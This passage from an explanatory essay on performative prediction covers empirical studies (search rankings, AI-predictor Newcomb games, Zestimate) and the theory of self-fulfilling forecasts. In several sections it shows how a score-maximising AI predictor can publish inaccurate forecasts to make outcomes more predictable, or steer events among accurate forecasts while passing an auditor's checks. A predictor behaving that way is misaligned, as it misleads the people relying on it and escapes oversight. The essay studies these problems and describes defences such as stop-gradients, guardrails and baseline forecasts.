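Like the range of influence, performative power measures the size of the influence, not its steepness.

An upper limit on P would still be useful, because a small P keeps the self-consistent forecasts close together. If P is 0.05 and the outcome probability under today's forecast is 30%, every self-consistent forecast lies between 25% and 35%. But experiments provide only lower limits, because the most powerful action may be one that nobody tried. P is also an average, so a firm that could move a tenth of its users by 50 percentage points and the rest not at all would have a P of only 0.05.

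Hardt and colleagues study how competition affects a firm's power in a model where people change their own features to get a better prediction. A monopoly can have a lot of power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person, but two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. This result concerns what one firm can do alone, so it doesn't cover firms that share an underlying model.

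### The search experiment

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment to measure this in *An engine not a camera*.

The researchers built a browser extension that acted on each search before the results page appeared. It randomly swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or left the page alone. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, excluding each person's first four days, and 98.9% of those clicks were on Google.

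The first result on Google received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when it swapped places with the second. When it swapped with the third, it lost 27 points, more than half its traffic. It lost 66% of its clicks when it was demoted and placed below advertisements and shopping boxes, compared with a page that had neither, though this figure comes from the 3.2% of events in which Google had shown a shopping box.

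The researchers approached participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, however, that the Commission's case file reports an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. If a search engine kept giving worse results, its users might eventually trust it less or leave. The case file describes a test on Bing that had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse.

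These numbers show the size of the influence but not its steepness, because a position on a page is not a probability. But they suggest how steep a ranking's influence can be. Suppose an engine orders results by their predicted share of clicks. If the forecasts for the top two results are nearly equal, raising the lower one slightly swaps them, and the demoted result loses about 19 points.

The experiment also found something close to several self-consistent forecasts in a working system. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. An engine that put the usual second result on top because it predicted that result would get the most clicks would have been right, and the same is true of the third. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to stable. Google's usual order still looked better, because its first result attracted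 more clicks in the top position than the others did there. Finding that difference requires an experiment, because it doesn't show up in an engine's record of predicting which result will get the most clicks. The finding is an average over many kinds of search, and someone looking for their own bank's website would probably click on it in any position.

### People who believe an AI has predicted them

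Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change a choice because they think an AI system has already predicted it. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. (No AI system made any prediction in the experiment. The researchers set the answers in advance.)

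| Study | Participants | Comparison | Share who gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI predictor / random wheel | 41% / 26% |
| 2 | 601 | AI, without a chat / AI, after a chat / random generator | 45% / 42% / 15% |
| 3 | 303 | Human expert / AI / no predictor, in imagined scenarios | 37% / 27% / 11% |

Across the first two studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the sure reward by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In the third study, which used hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, mobile data and freelance work, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat stronger effect than an AI system's (odds ratio 1.67). The influence therefore seems to come from believing that someone or something can predict people, not from anything specific to AI.

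These three studies don't measure steepness directly, because nobody saw the prediction before choosing. They compare having a predictor with having none, and the number it gave didn't vary. They do show that a secret forecast can affect people who know it exists, at least when it is about their own choice.

A fourth study, with 201 participants, comes closer to measuring a slope. Each person played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The system always predicted one box for half of the participants and two boxes for the other half. In the last round, 30.6% of the two-box group took one box. Naito and Shirado report that 59.2% of all predictions in that round were right, which implies that about 49% of the one-box group took one box. If the two policies count as forecasts of 100% and 0%, the average slope is 0.49 − 0.31, or about 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.07.

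That is far below 1, but it is an average across the whole range, and the curve could be much steeper in places. The average also mixes two effects. People in the second group found Box B empty every time, so they had an ordinary reason to start taking Box A as well, whether or not they thought the system could predict them.

In the fourth study, the predictions became more accurate, from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The system never changed them. Accuracy rose because participants adjusted to the predictions, as they would with any self-fulfilling forecast. But participants' belief in the system's accuracy stayed at about 58%, so better results didn't increase their trust over five rounds. Trust could still grow over years of use.

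How much people say they trust a predictor may be a poor guide to how that trust affects their choices. In Study 2, participants had no evidence about the AI's record and guessed that it would be right about 62% of the time. Someone who treated their own choice as evidence of the prediction would expect taking one box to pay more only if they thought the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar guesses, so asking people how accurate they thought the AI was would have revealed little of the difference in how they acted.

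### House prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic estimate of each home's market value, called the Zestimate. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used updates to Zillow's algorithm as a natural experiment, since an update can change a home's estimate when nothing about the home has changed. They found that listings and sales responded significantly to the estimate. In turn, each listing or sale quickly affected the Zestimates of that home and comparable ones.

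An error in an estimate could therefore affect a sale price and then other estimates. In the simulations in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, however, disturbances soon faded, as they do when each trip round the loop passes on only part of the error. This corresponds to a slope below 1 near current prices. The result is the best sign from any of these markets that a widely read forecast can influence its outcome and stay below the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a second, distant set of prices and estimates that also agree with each other.

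The harm from a predictor's influence also depends on the size of its original errors. According to *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, estimates tend to be more accurate for homes in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. If sale prices followed the estimate with a slope of 0.4 everywhere, an estimate 10% too low in a poor neighbourhood would lower the price by about 4%, while one 3% too low in a rich neighbourhood would lower it by about 1.2%. The same slope would therefore do more damage in poorer neighbourhoods.

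### Where could the steepness reach 1?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that predictions influence outcomes in every significant social prediction problem, to varying degrees. Steepness is plausibly far below 1 when the outcome is one person's own choice and the forecast doesn't trigger anyone else's decision. The closest thing to a measurement is the slope of 0.18 from the repeated game, where everyone saw the predictions and had money at stake on them. Steepness is probably also far below 1 for house prices, since buyers and sellers can inspect a home and form their own opinion of it.

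When people's choices add up, a weak response by each person could still produce a steep response overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point in a bank's published chance of failing makes another 0.18% of its depositors leave. The steepness then passes 1 if each extra 1% of depositors who leave raises the chance of failing by more than about 5.5 points. If the bank would certainly survive losing 20% of its depositors and certainly fail after losing 30%, its chance of failing rises by an average of 10 points per 1% in between, which gives an average steepness of 1.8.

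Steep responses today are most likely in yes-or-no decisions, even where the total influence is modest. Search rankings and hospitals provide examples. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of clinical model in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A high predicted risk that a patient will return to hospital can prompt extra care that prevents the return, so the response is self-defeating. If the response is also continuous, that patient has only one accurate forecast. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. If they withdraw it at a fixed level of risk, the same patient could have two accurate forecasts, as with the hospital's treatment cut-off.

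Measuring this influence directly for bank failures would mean assigning random failure forecasts to real banks, which regulators are unlikely to permit. An experimenter could instead use invented banks and small stakes, as Naito and Shirado did with their boxes, and show forecasts at many levels to groups of depositors who can see one another leave.

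## If there is only one self-consistent forecast, will a predictor report it, and is it safe?

When several forecasts are self-consistent, a predictor could steer events without ever publishing an inaccurate one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that moves one step up or down at a time. If the published forecast of a step up is between 25% and 75%, the chance of a step up equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is accurate. Suppose the number starts at 0, and a predictor publishes 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. The number will reach 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay close to it. An auditor comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would find no inaccuracy.

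If the response were weaker, so that the chance of a step up was 0.3 + 0.4p, 50% would be the only accurate forecast. A predictor that published 50% every time would have no control over where the number went. The argument that weak influence makes a pure predictor safer is that it can't choose among accurate forecasts when there is only one. This assumes that the predictor will report the accurate forecast and that publishing it does no harm, but a forecast could be the only accurate one without either being true.

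### Why an inaccurate forecast can score higher

A scoring rule awards a forecaster points based on the forecast and what then happened. Let S(p, q) be the average score from publishing p when the event has probability q. The rule is proper if no forecast scores better than the true probability, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. The quadratic score (1 minus the squared loss) and the logarithmic score (the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed) are both strictly proper. Developers use the logarithmic loss to train language models to predict text.

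These definitions assume that the forecast doesn't change q. If it does, q is f(p), and the average quadratic score becomes

S(p, f(p)) = 1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared term penalizes inaccuracy. The last term penalizes unpredictability, and is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when it is certain or impossible. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, even if its forecast becomes somewhat less accurate, as in the biased-coin example.

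Suppose a shaky bank's chance of failing is f(p) = 0.16 + 0.2p, where p is the published forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 20%, which earns an average score of 0.84. A forecast of 10% leads to an 18% chance of failure. The 8-point error lowers the score by 0.0064, but the penalty for unpredictability falls from 0.16 to 0.1476, so the score rises to 0.846, the highest any forecast can earn. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore publish 10% for a bank with an 18% chance of failing, even though the steepness is only 0.2.

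For the invented bank, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.4p, the highest-scoring forecast is 0%, which gives the bank a 6% chance of failing. This is better for the bank than the accurate forecast of 10%, but only by luck. For a weaker bank with f(p) = 0.54 + 0.4p, the only accurate forecast is 90%, and the highest-scoring one is 100%, which raises the chance of failing from 90% to 94%.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response with steepness below 1 for which p* is the only self-consistent forecast but not the highest-scoring one. Under a strictly proper rule, the average score of an accurate forecast, S(q, q), is a strictly convex function of q, so some accurate forecasts score higher than others. If the outcome's probability follows the forecast almost one for one,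 a forecaster can report one of the higher-scoring probabilities and still be nearly accurate.

A little calculus shows how common the problem is. Let G(p) = S(p, p), and let g be the slope of G. When the forecast rises slightly, the score changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so the forecast can be the best one only if the second term is also zero. That requires either that the forecast has no influence at that point (f′ = 0) or that g is zero there. For the quadratic score, g is zero only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that a highest-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent.

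### How far from accurate?

Setting the same expression to zero gives p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), which limits the error. For the quadratic score, g/g′ is p − ½, so the highest-scoring forecast misses by at most L|p − ½|, which is never more than L/2. For the shaky bank, this limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the 8-point miss. By the error bound, the forecast is then at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the self-consistent one. At a steepness of 0.05, both limits are about 2.5 points. The logarithmic score has a smaller limit on the miss, about 0.22L.

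A score-maximising predictor is therefore almost honest when its influence is very weak, but not when the steepness is just below the threshold. For a fragile bank with the earlier response 0.05 + 0.9p, the accurate forecast, 50%, has the lowest average quadratic score of any forecast, 0.75. Forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the highest, 0.95. Publishing 0% leads to a 5% chance of failure and publishing 100% to a 95% chance, so a score-maximising predictor would still choose between two very different futures.

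If the response is a rising straight line with a steepness below ½, the quadratic score has a single peak. Above ½, the score curves upward, so the best forecast is always 0% or 100%. A steepness between ½ and 1 therefore guarantees exactly one accurate forecast, but 0% and 100% can tie for the highest score.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 random straight-line responses and the quadratic score. On average, the highest-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. Because the responses were invented, these results show that large errors are possible, but not how large they would be in practice.

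### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

For a single event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the steepness has a known limit L, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. The rule uses a function g that grows exponentially. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K, so the forecast misses by at most L/K.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. To keep the miss within one point when L is 0.5, K has to be 50. The penalty for misreporting a probability by a given amount is then about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one half. Few people would pay a human forecaster on those terms, and an AI system trained this way might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

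With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives such a guarantee. If the designer knows only that the steepness is at most L, some error remains possible under every rule, and for small L that error is at least proportional to L. For example, the exponential rule doesn't give the guarantee for a bank that could survive, merge or fail.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Another approach is to change how the predictor improves its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson study predictors that treat the outcome probability as fixed while they adjust the forecast. Machine-learning programmers do this with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when calculating which adjustment would raise the score.

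With a stop-gradient, the term g(p)f′(p) disappears, and the score appears to change at the rate g′(p)(f(p) − p). This is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high. At the shaky bank's 10% forecast, a small increase would raise the score at a rate of 0.16 by improving accuracy, and lower it at the same rate by making failure less predictable. A score-maximising predictor stays at 10%, but one with a stop-gradient leaves out the second effect and moves towards 20%.

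Such a predictor can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. If publishing p results in probability q, and p is the best forecast for that fixed q, then p must equal q, because under a strictly proper scoring rule only q has the best expected score. Conversely, if p = f(p), no other forecast has a better expected score against f(p).

Treutlein and Hudson also describe this as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast p to score well against q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). At a Nash equilibrium, where neither part can do better by changing only its own choice, p is self-consistent. If the forecasting part instead moves first and accounts for how q will follow, it again maximises S(p, f(p)).

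Ordinary training on observed outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient. The predictor publishes a forecast, the bank fails or survives, and the training algorithm adjusts the predictor towards that outcome, treating it as given. For a single event with a continuous response and only one self-consistent forecast, small enough adjustments lead the predictor to that forecast from any starting point, because f(p) is always on the same side of p as the self-consistent forecast.

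Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can work similarly. If each trader is too small to move the price much, each effectively treats the outcome as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson find that the equilibrium prices are then close to self-consistent.

Developers can accidentally undo this protection. A system trained by trial and error, which tries different forecasts and repeats those that scored best, learns to maximise S(p, f(p)) again. The same can happen if developers compare many training methods and keep the one with the lowest total loss over a long run. Even if each method uses a stop-gradient, the comparison favours methods that made outcomes easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson add that a model can learn a different objective from the one its training rewarded, and pursue it in new situations.

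### One accurate forecast can be a bad one

Even a predictor that always finds the unique stable forecast can do badly by its own measure. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which the unique stable model has the highest loss of any model. Their case has the same form as the earlier example of a fund that pushes a price in the direction of its bet and pays to hold its position.

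Suppose a fund's position θ moves the price by 0.7θ, and holding the position costs 0.5θ². The fund gains 0.7θ² from the price change, so its profit is 0.2θ². Every position except zero is profitable, but retraining leads to zero because it is the only stable position. A fund that starts with θ = 1 sees a price change of 0.7, treats it as fixed, and concludes that its best position is 0.7. The next positions are 0.49 and 0.343, and its profit falls from 0.2 to 0.098 to 0.048, and eventually toward zero. If the fund could take positions ten times as large, its maximum profit would be 100 times as large, so the gap in profit between the stable position and the best one has no limit.

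This happens when ε is above γ/(2β), half the threshold below which retraining is guaranteed to converge. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the worst model. For a probability forecast under squared loss, γ/(2β) is ½, which is also the steepness at which the highest-scoring forecast jumps to 0% or 100%. Miller and colleagues also prove that below γ/(2β), under an additional condition on how the data respond, the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so a stable model inside the permitted set can't be the worst.

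"Worst" here refers only to the predictor's loss. The profit the fund lost came from moving a price it had bet on, and other investors might be glad that retraining stopped this. Under squared loss, the worst accurate forecast is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Neither a low loss nor a high one means that the outcome is good for anyone.

Accurate forecasts can also harm the people they describe. Suppose the fragile bank's baseline chance of failing is 10%. If a forecaster publishes the accurate forecast of 50% for 1,000 such banks, about 500 will fail instead of about 100. The forecast causes about 400 extra failures, even though no other forecast would have been accurate. Weaker influence does less damage. The invented bank's chance of failing rises from 7% to 10%, or 30 more failures per 1,000.

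Uniqueness therefore determines which forecast is accurate, but not whether to publish it. Treutlein and Hudson's condition requires "a unique safe fixed point", and someone has to check separately that the fixed point is safe.

### Separating the prediction from the decision to publish

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system that makes this separation. They would train a model, called the Predictor, to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of records. Ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, would then control what gets released.

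The design works in three stages. During training, the Predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is this bank to fail if the system publishes 10%?" It treats the published number as an intervention, not as evidence about how weak the bank already was. The Predictor in effect estimates the response function, which gives one answer for each possible published number q, so it doesn't need to solve for a self-consistent forecast.

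Events after publication do not feed back into the same training run. A later run may include them, but only as ordinary records. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after deployment, which rules out the hidden selection that Treutlein and Hudson warn about.

The Scaffold applies the consistency condition when it releases a forecast, by looking for a number that is self-consistent according to the Predictor's estimates. If several numbers pass, it chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If none passes, it can publish the number that comes closest. In the earlier example of a supervisor who rescues any bank with a forecast of at least 50%, the closest number is 50%, which would still be off by 30 points.

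The Scaffold can also withhold the answer. A safety check, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to compare the chance of a specified harm if the system publishes with the chance if it doesn't. It blocks the answer if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), would rise by more than a set amount. If the harm were a bank's failure and the limit were 1, the system would release the invented bank's 10% forecast, which raises the log-odds by 0.39. It would withhold the fragile bank's 50% forecast, which raises them by 2.2. (Bengio and colleagues have much larger harms in mind, which would take many coordinated errors to bring about.)

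If each question had only one self-consistent forecast, the Scaffold would have no ties to break. An auditor could check a published forecast by testing whether it is self-consistent, without also asking why the system chose it over others.

The Guardrail would still have a decision to make, and the Predictor could still misjudge the response. Suppose the Predictor believes that the bank's response is 0.06 + 0.4p when it is really 0.06 + 0.6p. The Scaffold would publish 10%, the only number that passes its test, and 12% of such banks would fail. The true self-consistent forecast is 15%. The Predictor could easily make this mistake, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that a predictor often can't learn the response from ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, deliberate cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training records.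 It is an open question how well lessons from such cases would carry over to a bank run.

Their main safety argument, which doesn't rely on uniqueness, is that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the records about equally well, and that training has no signal that would favour them. They prove a bound on the chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, but they argue only informally for its key assumptions and don't test a working system. The guarantee also covers one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't address several weak predictors whose combined influence is strong.

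### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes removing the choice between accurate forecasts by publishing a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A set is self-consistent in his sense if it contains exactly the outcomes that could result when readers adopt all, any part, or none of it as their forecast. Adopting none of it leads to the baseline. There can be many such sets, and the system reports the smallest.

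If the answer has to be an interval, the smallest one is easy to find under two conditions. First, the outcome must vary continuously with a single-number forecast and never fall as that forecast rises. Second, publishing a range must never lead to an outcome outside the range of outcomes that its individual numbers would produce. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly revising the forecast, starting at the baseline.

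For the invented bank, repeated revision from the baseline of 7% gives 8.8%, 9.5%, 9.8% and so on towards 10%, so the system would report "7% to 10%". If readers settle on any number in that range, the outcome will be between 8.8% and 10%, which is also in the range. Although there is only one self-consistent forecast, the range is 3 points wide because it also covers the case where readers ignore the report.

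The error bound limits the width. If a is the baseline, the interval is at most

|f(a) − a| / (1 − L)

wide. The numerator is the miss that would result from publishing the baseline as the forecast. For the invented bank the bound is 3 points, which is the interval's exact width. If L were 0.1 and publishing the baseline moved the outcome by half a point, the interval would be less than 0.6 points wide. For the fragile bank, it would run from 10% to 50%.

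Low steepness alone doesn't make the interval narrow. Suppose depositors panic because someone has published a forecast, whatever the number is, and the bank's chance of failing rises from 10% to 50%. The steepness is zero, because every forecast has the same effect, but the interval still runs from 10% to 50%. For the interval to be narrow, both the number and the act of publishing it must have little effect.

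Self-defeating responses violate the first condition, but we can still work out the smallest interval if the second holds. Suppose a road's chance of jamming is 0.7 − 0.4p when the published forecast is p, and its baseline is 60%. Publishing 60% would make the chance 46%, and the smallest self-consistent interval is 46% to 60%. The only self-consistent forecast, 50%, is inside this interval rather than at one end.

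Even when influence is strong, this answer doesn't require a choice between self-consistent forecasts, as a single forecast would. But it does depend on a choice that people make beforehand. In Heitzig's start-up example, the smallest set leaves out both optimistic forecasts because repeated revision from the baseline never reaches them. An alternative rule requires the set to include every self-consistent forecast, which gives 10% to 90%. That range treats all the accurate forecasts alike but gives the founder very little information.

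Heitzig suggests that his rule could serve as one of the audited criteria in the design of Bengio and colleagues, though their Scaffold releases one number and his rule gives a set. A range could also make a safety check more cautious. If a supervisor wants to act whenever a bank's risk is above 8% and the answer is "7% to 10%", the supervisor can see that the decision depends on how depositors react, and could look more closely before deciding. But the system has to know how people would respond to ranges as well as to single numbers, and only the answer it publishes ever gets tested.

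### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

The simplest way to avoid steering is to forecast the baseline. There is always exactly one, however sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on the problem tried to remove the forecast's influence, for instance by asking an AI system about worlds that its answer can't affect.

Developers could also make proper scoring rules work as intended by withholding a random tenth of the forecasts and scoring only those. Since nobody reads the withheld forecasts, their contents can't affect the outcomes, and the predictor's expected score is highest when it forecasts honestly. The exception is when people react to the existence of a secret forecast, as some participants did in Naito and Shirado's experiments.

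The drawback is that the baseline misses by |f(a) − a| once people act on it. This error is the numerator of the bound on Heitzig's interval, so when that interval is narrow, the baseline is also nearly right. The table compares the possible answers for the two banks, assuming readers treat any single number as an ordinary forecast.

| What the system publishes | Invented bank, steepness 0.4 | Fragile bank, steepness 0.9 |
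|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% fail | 10% fail |
| Baseline | publishes 7%, 8.8% fail | publishes 10%, 14% fail |
| Self-consistent forecast | publishes 10%, 10% fail | publishes 50%, 50% fail |
| Highest quadratic score | publishes 0%, 6% fail | publishes 0% or 100%, 5% or 95% fail |
| Heitzig's interval | publishes 7% to 10%, between 7% and 10% fail | publishes 10% to 50%, between 10% and 50% fail |

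For the invented bank, the baseline and the self-consistent forecast are only 3 points apart, so the choice of which to publish would seldom change a depositor's or supervisor's decision. For the fragile bank, the baseline is 4 points too low but leads to about 360 fewer failures per 1,000 banks than the accurate forecast. A supervisor deciding how much money to set aside for rescues would need to know the number of failures after publication, and the baseline would understate it. A forecaster who mainly wanted to avoid causing failures would do better to publish the baseline, or nothing.
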